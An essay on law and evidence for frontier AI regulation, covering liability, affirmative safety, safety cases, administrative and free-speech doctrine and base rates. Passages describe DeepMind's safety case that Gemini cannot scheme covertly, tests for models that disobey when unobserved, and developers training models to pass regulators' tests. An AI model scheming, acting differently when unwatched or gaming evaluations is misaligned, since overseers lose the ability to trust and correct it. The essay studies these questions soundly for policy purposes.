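The developer has the model and the training records, and employs many of the people who understand them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes an "enormous asymmetry" of knowledge between frontier developers and nearly everyone else. Outside experts don't fully make up for this asymmetry, because many used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. The developer can also produce the evidence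 most easily, since it can keep records during training that an outsider would have to reconstruct later.

Another argument is that the developer profits from the release while strangers bear much of the risk, so the developer should pay to find out how large the risk is. This seems a fair reason to make developers pay for testing, but a weaker reason to keep a model off the market when the evidence is unclear, because users would also lose its benefits.

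Developers may also benefit from not investigating their products' risks. A company that does investigate can cite its diligence in court, but Ramakrishnan points out that records of the investigation also help plaintiffs show that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. The company may then owe punitive damages as well as compensation. Liability can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. If a developer publishes a model's weights, victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove that the attacker used that model, whereas a developer that provides access through its own servers may have logs that prove it.

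Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the developer owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The more profitable release would do $5 trillion in damage if it went wrong, and the other would do $1 trillion. Strict liability makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless, but either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule works better because a careful developer might escape liability, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem remains severe.

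In 2024 he argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on liability instead. He has changed his mind because, he writes, "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". He now wants a law that requires developers to investigate and reduce their risks and gives independent parties the power to check that they do.

A duty to investigate falls short of making developers prove safety. It removes the advantage of not looking, but it doesn't settle what happens after an inconclusive investigation. In *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, like Casper and colleagues, defends reporting duties even where the science is too weak for substantive requirements, as it would be if current safety tests were "no better than junk".

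Ramakrishnan proposes a limited shift of the burden in lawsuits. If a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals that go further and presume an AI system was defective unless the developer shows otherwise. Such presumptions typically help someone whom a system has already harmed, whereas a presumption based on the record of other models would apply before the new model had done anything.

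### How drug companies and reactor designers meet the burden

American drug law makes companies prove safety. The statute, in govinfo's *New drugs*, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must include full reports of the studies of its safety and effectiveness. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the government can refuse approval without finding that the drug is harmful. It can refuse because the results "do not show" that the drug is safe, because there is too little information to tell, or because the company left out a reasonably applicable test. The burden continues after approval, since the underlying act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the government withdraw approval when new evidence means that a drug is "not shown to be safe".

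A company seeking approval for a drug has to show that it is safe under the conditions on the proposed label, using the tests that are reasonably available. It doesn't have to prove that the drug is safe for everybody at every dose. A general-purpose model has no such label. The same model may write software and answer questions about viruses, so a law modelled on drug approval would first have to specify the uses for which a developer must prove safety.

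*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an American nuclear reactor design is acceptable only if its core is expected to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. At that limit, a country with 100 reactors should expect core damage about once a century. The regulator also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks Americans face.

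Nobody could establish the core damage figure by watching one reactor. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*,

so a single reactor would have to run for about 30,000 years without core damage. Engineers instead calculate the figure from what they know about the parts and how they can fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why this is harder for AI. Engineers design a reactor to a precise specification and can list its hazards systematically, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change when someone fine-tunes it or gives it new tools.

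### Affirmative safety and the safety case

Wasil and colleagues proposed applying these industries' approach to AI. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a maximum for each, and developers would have to show "affirmative safety" by presenting evidence that they keep every risk below its maximum. As illustrations, they suggested maximums of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Their table doesn't give a period for these figures. A 1 in 100,000 risk per year and a 1 in 100,000 risk per model are very different standards if developers release dozens of models a year.

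The evidence could concern the model's outputs, internal workings or training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. One proposed test uses models that give identical answers, though some of the models would disobey instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety. Another 2024 paper, *Certified Safe*, called for serious consideration of an approval regime for frontier AI but listed several measures that governments should seriously pursue before applying one.

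Developers and governments have since focused on the safety case as the form this proof might take. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a company might claim that releasing its model won't significantly help untrained people make biological weapons. It could argue that the model lacks the ability to help, or that its safeguards keep untrained people from using that ability. It might support the first argument with a trial in which novices did no better with the model than with a search engine, and the second with the results of experts' attempts to get past the safeguards.

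That would not satisfy safety engineers from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to its retirement. Developers should identify the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record what risk remains and who accepted it. They argue that most AI safety cases start much later. The developer trains a model, looks for problems, and calls it safe if it can't find any. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. The paper also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

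### Attempts to rely on a real safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

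Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months checking DeepMind's argument, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and making its structure unusually clear. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion. They also had to work out which hazards the case should cover, which DeepMind could presumably have told them with far less effort.

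They doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update that nobody was trying to hide, from the security company CrowdStrike, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Their other main example, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because it falls below their own threshold. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that a single change by someone with the right access can do great damage.

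The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters for safety, that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in actual use. The reviewers concluded that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision. But they judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

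Barrett and Bloomfield then worked with a new team on a trial, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The team imagined a customer called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, team members played the company's safety experts and the executive who had to decide whether to use the agent. Manufacturers routinely build on a supplier's safety case for a component, so the team tried to build on DeepMind's.

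DeepMind's safety case didn't work for RobotCorp because it covered use within Google and relied on Google's oversight, which RobotCorp wouldn't get with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and neither DeepMind nor the reviewers had resolved some objections to the case. The team restricted the agent to product development and designed new controls, but still lacked evidence that the controls would work. In the end, the team changed the question from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

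RobotCorp is fictional, and the trial doesn't independently confirm the review because Barrett led both. The trial does show that one company's proof may have little value to its customers. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers of the most capable systems can still argue that their models are unable to cause harm. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and wouldn't cause harm anywhere, but Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does so.

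### Is the burden a ban under another name?

Drug companies and reactor designers routinely show that a risk is below some level under stated conditions, so the common objection that nobody can prove a negative is wrong in its simple form. But a developer that relied on testing alone would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result would hold only if people used the model in the same ways as the testers.

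If no developer can meet the burden, the rule is in effect a ban. A legislature might then avoid having to defend that ban, because each refusal would look like the developer's own failure. Anthropic's experience suggests this worry is realistic. The company used to require itself to write an "affirmative case" on the risks from misaligned models when its models crossed a threshold in AI research ability. Its 2026 policy instead recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic says it can't commit to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also quotes a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

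One way to tell whether a burden of proof amounts to a ban is to apply it to past models. Six of the ten comparable models turned out not to help novices. The presumption is rebuttable in practice if their developers could have shown this with the tests available at the time. If none of them could have, it is a ban on the whole class, and the state should have to defend it as one. The state might succeed, but it would need the precautionary argument about the size of the risk.

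Established companies may also gain, since they can afford lawyers and laboratories that a new rival can't. Four person-months of review is a trivial expense for a developer that spends $100 million training a model, but long laboratory trials and repeated rounds of questions would cost much more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. That would save money, but it would also let developers answer a generic argument for danger with an equally generic one for safety.

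Requiring proof of safety can cause harmful delays. In drug approval, as Sunstein pointed out, long trials protect some patients, but others die because treatment is delayed. A single round of the DeepMind review took three months, and a developer that had to answer objections might need several rounds. If it releases a new model every few months, it could finish proving a model safe after that model is obsolete. Starting the safety case during development, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, would shorten the wait, but it wouldn't help much if the missing evidence had to come from a long laboratory study of the finished model.

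### How much proof is enough

Suppose the company has run no tests, and the regulator knows only that four of ten comparable models were dangerous. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the company wins whoever bears the burden, because the statistic implies a 60% chance that its model is harmless. Lawmakers could forbid the company to rely on a bare statistic, but they would then have to explain why the regulator may rely on the same one.

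Under a stricter standard of proof, it matters who bears the burden. If the initial chance of danger is 40%, we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how strong the company's evidence of safety would need to be to meet that standard.

| How sure the regulator must be that the model is harmless | Highest acceptable chance that it is dangerous | How many times likelier the company's evidence must be if the model is harmless than if it is dangerous |
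|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | just under 50% | no further evidence needed |
| 75% | 25% | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | about 13 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | about 67,000 |

A decent test might meet the second standard, but no existing test may be able to meet the last. People who agree that developers should prove safety can therefore disagree about whether a given model should be on the market.

Existing proposals leave much of this open. Anthropic doesn't say how strong a "strong argument" must be, and admits that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a developer who only has to convince itself can always do so if it wants to badly enough. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments, but they would need a standard too. RobotCorp's draft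 safety case had a precise target of 1 in 10,000, but the team hadn't derived it from anything.

Feakins and colleagues favour a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. This avoids an arbitrary number, but somebody still has to judge what a reduction in risk is worth. In the earlier example, where an attack would do $10 trillion in harm and a fully effective ban would cost $10 billion, release is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 1,000. If the attack would do a tenth as much harm, the limit rises to 1 in 100. The legislature can't set a sensible standard without estimating the harm, so it still has to answer at least one of the questions that shifting the burden of proof to developers seemed to avoid.

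## Whether a general rule needs the evidence that a verdict needs

Most people object when a prosecutor charges one of 25 prisoners only because 24 of them are guilty. Few object to a speed limit, though it also relies on a generalization. Fast driving is dangerous on the whole, but most speeding trips hurt nobody. The state needs evidence about a particular developer's model if restricting that developer is like convicting the prisoner, but a good base rate might be enough if it is like setting a speed limit.

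### Laws that bind harmless people

Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization* (2007), defend laws that rely on generalizations, including criminal laws. They start from what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called *evidentiary offenses*, acts that the law forbids because people who do them are usually also doing something worse. In seventeenth-century England, it was an offence to possess property from a shipwreck with its identifying marks removed. An honest buyer might have painted over the old owner's name, but most such property was stolen. Today, travellers who carry more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States must report it. Carrying the money is legal, but failing to report it can bring up to five years in prison, because people who carry that much are more likely than others to be laundering it or dealing in drugs.

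American courts have sometimes struck down such laws. Shops used to get refunds for unsold magazines by returning only the covers, and dishonest shops then sold the rest. New York made it a crime to sell a magazine without its cover, but in 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because a seller might be innocent. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut rule that charged higher university fees to students who had recently had an address in another state, without giving them a chance to show that they had really moved to Connecticut. Within two years the Court abandoned the doctrine behind that decision, since nearly every law draws imprecise lines. For example, a voting age of 18 excludes some sensible 17-year-olds and doesn't let them qualify by proving their good judgment.

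Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that ordinary verdicts carry the same kind of risk. If 99% of the people who sell coverless magazines are committing fraud, the law will punish an honest seller about once in a hundred cases. Proof beyond reasonable doubt probably allows about as many mistakes. They concede that an evidentiary offense adds a source of error, because the court may also be wrong about whether the defendant sold the magazine at all. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of punishing someone who did nothing really wrong is

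1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%.

But they think lawmakers should weigh this extra risk against the guilty people the rule catches, instead of rejecting all such rules because of it.

A requirement for individual proof may also achieve less than it appears to. Florida treats anyone who possesses more than 28 grams of cocaine as a trafficker. Illinois requires proof that the defendant intended to sell, but lets the jury infer this from the quantity. A user who has a large supply but doesn't intend to sell it is in about the same danger in either state, and Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that Florida's version may be better because the presumption is in a public statute. Similarly, if the law required an AI regulator to find that a particular model was dangerous, the regulator might base the finding on the same four models out of ten.

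Critics object that such rules are over-inclusive, covering people who pose no danger. According to Schauer and Zeckhauser, the philosopher Douglas Husak considers it profoundly unjust to convict someone for an act that merely indicates wrongdoing. The objection looks serious for AI. If the regulator bans every model comparable to the last ten, and the next ten resemble them, it will stop four dangerous models and six harmless ones, so only 40% of the banned models will be dangerous, far below 99%.

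A speed limit does much worse by this measure, since nearly everyone it slows down would have arrived safely anyway. People tolerate it because driving more slowly is a small burden. How much over-inclusion is acceptable therefore depends on how much the rule burdens the people it covers. A base rate of four in ten could justify making all ten developers run a test, but a ban that is wrong six times in ten would be justified only if it prevented a very large harm.

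Schauer and Zeckhauser answer the charge of injustice mainly by arguing that people know about the rule in advance. A traveller who hides $20,000 gets little sympathy, even if he earned it honestly, because he could have declared it on a form. The prisoner in the yard never had that option. This answer works well for a duty to report or test a model, but it is weaker for a ban, because a developer can comply with a ban only by giving up the product.

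### One company or all of them

American constitutional law distinguishes a rule for a class from a decision about particular parties, a distinction established by two tax cases from Denver. In the first, *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of adjoining land. The owners objected in writing that, among other things, the charges were "outrageously large" and their lots had gained less from the paving than the city wanted them to pay. The city council confirmed the charges without giving the owners a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal."

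The second case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), arose after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A company that owned land there complained that it had not had a hearing, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it. He added that legislatures pass laws that hurt people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing each of them, and that people protect themselves through their power over those who make the rules. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved few owners, each affected "upon individual grounds".

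A law for frontier developers has features of both cases. Perhaps only a handful of companies would have to obey it, so hearing them all would be practical. But if the legislature's reason is that models of this class are often dangerous, the law doesn't affect any of them on individual grounds. Large AI companies also have more influence over lawmakers than most landowners in Denver did. The argument for an individual hearing is much stronger when an official must decide whether one company's model is too dangerous to release, because that company may know something about the model that would change the decision.

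The two Denver cases are about who must get a hearing, not how much evidence the state needs. But they suggest that generic arguments are naturally suited to justifying a rule that binds every developer, rather than an order against one.

*Londoner* could also affect the design of a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper on model licensing, concludes that the government must clearly define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A company generally has a stronger claim to a hearing before losing a licence than before being refused one. The paper finds only minimal obstacles in equal protection and in substantive due process, the doctrine that limits what a law may do regardless of the procedure the state follows.

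### How much evidence lawmakers need

An American legislature needs very little evidence for an ordinary economic law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), companies that supplied satellite television to blocks of flats challenged a federal statute that required them to get a local franchise if they wired together buildings with different owners, but not if one owner held all the buildings. The Federal Communications Commission told the appeals court that it knew of no good reason for the distinction except one that a judge on that court had proposed. The court called that reason "a naked intuition" and struck the requirement down.

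The Supreme Court reversed the decision without a dissent. Justice Thomas proposed two reasons Congress could have had. A single owner might bargain on behalf of all the tenants, and the first company to reach a block with many owners might gain a monopoly. The Court held that it didn't matter whether these assumptions were true or whether anyone in Congress had thought of them, because a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Justice Stevens agreed with the result but complained that this test is "tantamount to no review at all".

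Under this standard, Congress could license frontier developers without any base rate. But the standard only determines which decisions judges leave to elected politicians. A law can survive in court and still be unjustified, and people who want policy to follow evidence can fairly ask legislators for more than speculation.

Agencies usually need more evidence, because they may do only what a statute allows. The leading example is the Benzene case of 1980. Benzene causes leukemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that because no level of exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe, employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible unless industry proved some level safe. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Under the lead opinion, OSHA had to show that it was "at least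 more likely than not" that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk.

The words are the same as in a civil suit, but they apply to a different claim. OSHA didn't have to show that benzene would probably kill any particular worker. In the opinion's examples, a reasonable person might consider a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant, while a one in a billion chance of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly was not. So the agency needed to be at least 51% sure of a risk that might be only 0.1%. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it didn't have to calculate an exact probability.

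OSHA might have met this test even with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. At that rate, about 1 in 2,000 would die over a 45-year career, half the risk in the Court's example. OSHA lost largely because it had relied on a policy for all carcinogens instead of making a finding about benzene.

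That looks bad for generic arguments about AI, but much depends on whether a model is more like a factory or a chemical. OSHA needed a finding about benzene, not about the air in each factory, because benzene has the same properties everywhere. One finding could likewise cover all frontier models if they resemble factories that use the same chemical, but the regulator needs a finding for each model if each resembles a new chemical. A base rate of four in ten supports the second comparison, since it means that models of similar power differ in whether they have the dangerous capability. A court might still accept a 40% chance of that capability as a significant risk if the agency could also say something about how often it leads to harm.

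Two other parts of the case favour milder measures. The lead opinion said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests even for workers whose exposure was below a properly set limit, partly to check whether the limit was low enough. Justice Powell, whose vote was needed for a majority, did not rule out that a finding of significant risk "could rest in part on generic policies" if an agency adopted and supported them properly.

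OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquid benzene. An expert testified that a simple test could show whether benzene passes through the skin, and the appeals court said that OSHA should have obtained this information first. The Supreme Court did not decide whether OSHA needed it, because OSHA had not found that skin contact posed a significant risk. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a regulator that could easily test an AI model would have trouble defending a ban based on evidence about other companies' models.

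Other statutes require less of an agency. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged limits on lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm, but the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that people can be in danger without ever being harmed, and that the agency could draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts". He added that the more serious the possible harm, the smaller the probability needed to count as danger, much as in the expected loss formula.

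One reason for this leniency is that waiting for better science is also a policy choice. *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (Davis, 1985) describes an earlier asbestos case in which the government's own experts disagreed. Judge McGowan found that there were too few data for a fully informed finding of fact, so the decision was partly legislative. He asked the agency to identify the policy considerations behind its choice. According to Davis, Judge Bazelon warned in *Ethyl* that judges without scientific training are dangerously unreliable reviewers of such evidence.

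The U.S. Supreme Court has treated predictions similarly. In 1978 it held that the FCC didn't need complete factual support for a forecast when it ordered some newspaper owners to give up local broadcasting stations. In a later case, summarized by the law firm Severson, the FCC had asked the public for data on station ownership and received none, and the Court accepted a reasonable prediction based on the limited evidence the agency had. But since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so it would help an AI regulator if Congress wrote "endanger", or a similar word, into the law.

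European courts let regulators act on uncertain risks but not on purely hypothetical ones. In 1998 the EU withdrew permission to feed virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to livestock to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The court held that a precautionary measure can't rest on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically, but that the scientific data available at the time need only support the risk adequately, not prove it. The EU's scientific advisers had seen no immediate danger, but the court allowed the institutions to depart from that advice because they had given reasons based on other evidence.

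The table applies these standards to a regulator whose only evidence is that four of ten comparable models helped novices.

| Decision | What the state must show | Is four in ten enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic statute (*Beach*) | A conceivable reason | Yes, and so is much less |
| Agency rule under a statute like the one in *Ethyl* | A danger, on suggestive evidence | Probably |
| EU precautionary measure (*Pfizer*) | A risk with adequate scientific support | Probably, if the tests were sound |
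| Agency rule under a statute like the one in Benzene | A significant risk, more likely than not | Perhaps, with evidence linking the capability to harm |
| Civil verdict that this model is dangerous | That the claim is more likely true than not | No |

### If model weights are speech

US courts apply stricter standards to laws that restrict speech, and lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights count as speech. LawAI explains the two main tests in a 2026 commentary. *Strict scrutiny* usually applies to laws that depend on what a speaker says. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", and few laws survive. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to satisfy and applies to rules on commercial speech. Courts also use a version of it for laws that burden speech regardless of its content.

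Even the easier test requires far more evidence than *Beach* did. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a 1994 decision about cable television, the Supreme Court required the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will actually reduce them. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the appeals court in Washington sent back the FCC's limits on how large cable companies could grow because the agency had not met its burden under the First Amendment. *Beach* also involved cable operators, but the Supreme Court left their free speech claim open and considered only whether the law had a rational basis.

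A 2024 essay in Lawfare argued that weights aren't speech. Courts have sometimes protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work only as instructions to a machine. Paradis (2024) disagreed in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had just said that the protection for newspapers' editorial judgment also covers social media companies' decisions about what to show. Justice Barrett was less sure how far that protection goes. The Nation (2024) quotes her asking whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful".

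The question was still open in autumn 2026. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

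Those protections could conflict with requiring developers to prove their models safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, the state would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to release, and an inconclusive test would favour the developer.

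A better-targeted law might also face stricter review in court. If a licence requirement covered only models that can explain how to make a biological weapon, a company could argue that the requirement depends on the content of the model's answers. A requirement for all models that cost more than a certain amount to train would look more neutral, although training cost is a much weaker indicator of danger. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model enables people to do, not the ideas the model expresses. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

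Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, believes most current AI proposals would fail. But the examples in Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model may say much more directly than a safety test does. Recent decisions are also more favorable to regulators than Barthold's view suggests. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) notes that the Court upheld laws on age verification and on foreign-owned platforms under intermediate scrutiny.

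Even disclosure duties are being challenged in court. Elon Musk's AI company is contesting California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the lower court used an intermediate test and that the company wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny. If the company succeeds, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whether or not it concerns AI. Courts might then require some of the strongest evidence for the mildest measures, which need the least on any sensible theory of regulation. The underlying difficulty, according to the Yale Law Journal article *From Gods to Google*, is that a company can describe almost any regulation of digital products as a restraint on speech, because those products consist of words, images and symbols.

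### What carries over from the courtroom

Constitutional doctrine explains what American governments may do, but the worry about naked statistics is also moral. Whether that worry applies to a restriction on a developer depends on what was wrong with the verdicts in the yard, rodeo and bus company cases.

A criminal verdict blames someone, so a court that convicts the one innocent prisoner also publicly declares him a murderer. Requiring every frontier developer to test its models doesn't imply that any of them has done wrong, just as setting a speed limit doesn't imply that anyone is a reckless driver. This difference is real, but blame can't fully explain why base rates seem inadequate for a verdict. A gatecrasher who loses only has to pay for a ticket, and the jurors in Wells's experiments were reluctant to make a bus company pay for a dog. A ban based on the record of other companies'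 models could seem unfair in the same way, even if the regulator explained that it blamed nobody.

Most regulation also concerns the future, while verdicts concern the past, and Pierce explains in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998) why this makes proof easier for a regulator. A court must decide whether a chemical probably caused one person's cancer. An agency asks whether the chemical has some potential to cause future cancers in the population, and it may act even if its best estimate ranges from zero to a hundred deaths a year. According to Pierce, the United States regulates thousands of substances that rarely, if ever, could lead to a successful lawsuit, because the evidence shows that they probably injure some people but does not show which ones.

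Base rates suit this kind of question. Blue Bus's 80% share of traffic doesn't settle whether a blue bus hit Mrs. Brown, but it would be excellent evidence about who will cause most of next year's accidents. If the regulator claims only that the next model has a substantial chance of being dangerous, the record of the last ten models directly supports the claim. The claim would remain true even if the model turned out to be harmless.

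The comparison with next year's accidents is a good one before training, when there is no model to examine, but it is weaker once the model exists. A finished model either can or can't help a novice make a weapon, just as either a red or a blue bus hit Mrs. Brown. Only whether anyone will use it that way is still in the future. The regulator's position is then closer to the court's, except that a regulator can order a test and a court can't rerun an accident.

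Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people accept statistical rules more readily for institutions than for individuals, especially when the same institution faces the rule many times. A factory may pay a pollution charge because a monitor downwind gave a high reading, though the smoke came from somewhere else. Next month the monitor may miss some of the factory's own smoke, so the errors partly cancel out. An unnecessary month of testing could be this kind of error for a large developer. A mistaken ban on its main product is different, because it could bankrupt the company before later errors in its favor made up for the loss.

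Developers also choose their business, while people don't choose their race, so Di Bello and O'Neil's concern about exposing innocent members of a demographic group to extra risk doesn't apply. But choice alone can't justify a statistical judgment, since everyone at the rodeo chose to go, including the 499 who paid. It seems more important that building a frontier model may itself create the danger, whereas sitting in the stands doesn't make anyone a gatecrasher.

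A general rule also spreads its errors more fairly than the verdict against Blue Bus, which makes one company pay for its rival's accidents. A city could instead require both companies to record where every bus is at all times. To justify that rule, it would need to know only that buses sometimes hit people and that victims often can't identify them. The records would give the next victim evidence about which bus hit her. Testing and incident reports could likewise provide evidence about particular AI systems.

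### Giving developers a reason to be careful

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher worry that people have less reason to obey the law if a court will treat them the same whether or not they do. This worry applies to some restrictions but not to others. A speed limit rests on a generalization, but it avoids the problem because each driver can comply by slowing down. A permanent ban on releasing any frontier model gives a developer no comparable option.

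Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from a model and could spend $50 million on safeguards. The state presumes that the model is dangerous, but will allow its release if it passes a test. Without the safeguards it has a 60% chance of passing, and with them 90%. The safeguards are worth buying if

(increase in the chance of release) × (profit from release) > cost of the safeguards.

Here they increase the expected profit by 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, which is three times their cost. They don't increase it at all under an unconditional ban or if the state allows every model, although in the second case the developer may still worry about lawsuits and its reputation. So the incentive account counts against both a ban and doing nothing.

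The incentive also disappears if hardly any model can pass. If the same safeguards raised the chance of passing only from 1% to 3%, they would be worth $10 million to the developer, and it would not pay for them. The result must also depend on the developer's own work. Licensing half the applicants by lottery would let through as many models as a test that half of them pass, but it would not make any of them safer.

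Supporters of a ban could answer that it does create an incentive to build smaller models that fall outside the class. They would want that effect if they think no existing safeguard makes a frontier model acceptable. Their reply is consistent, but it depends on a claim about how well safeguards work, which the base rate doesn't establish. The four dangerous models may have come from developers that spent almost nothing on safeguards.

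Rebuttable rules can also reward the wrong effort. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a law that penalizes factories with broken windows, because owners who neglect their windows tend to neglect their workers' safety too. Once owners know about the law, some will fix the windows and leave the machines unguarded. An AI developer might train its model to pass the regulator's test without making it any safer, or keep it just below the size at which the law applies. The regulator would then have to keep checking whether models that pass are less dangerous than models that fail.

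## How reliable the base rates for frontier AI are

If a good base rate can justify a general rule, lawmakers need to know whether any good base rates exist for frontier AI. The figure of four dangerous models out of ten is hypothetical. Real arguments rely on incident reports, the absence of a catastrophe so far, expert forecasts and theory, and these vary widely in quality.

### One model, several rates

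The base rate depends on what the regulator compares the untested model with, even if every count is correct. The last ten comparable models give a rate of 40%, but the developer's own last three give a rate of zero if those were harmless. Using all software as the comparison also gives a rate near zero, because hardly any software can help a novice make a biological weapon.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this difficulty affects every leading account of probability, not just those that define it as a frequency. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that this model is dangerous" is incomplete until we add a condition such as "given that it is a frontier model". Adding one makes the statement clearer, but the regulator still has to decide which condition to use.

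Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson raised the problem of choosing a reference class in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), about the case of Charles Shonubi. The government classed him with other heroin smugglers from the same airport, but he also worked as a toll collector, and toll collectors carry very little heroin. Toll collectors are obviously the wrong class, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes that class and settles the difficult cases.

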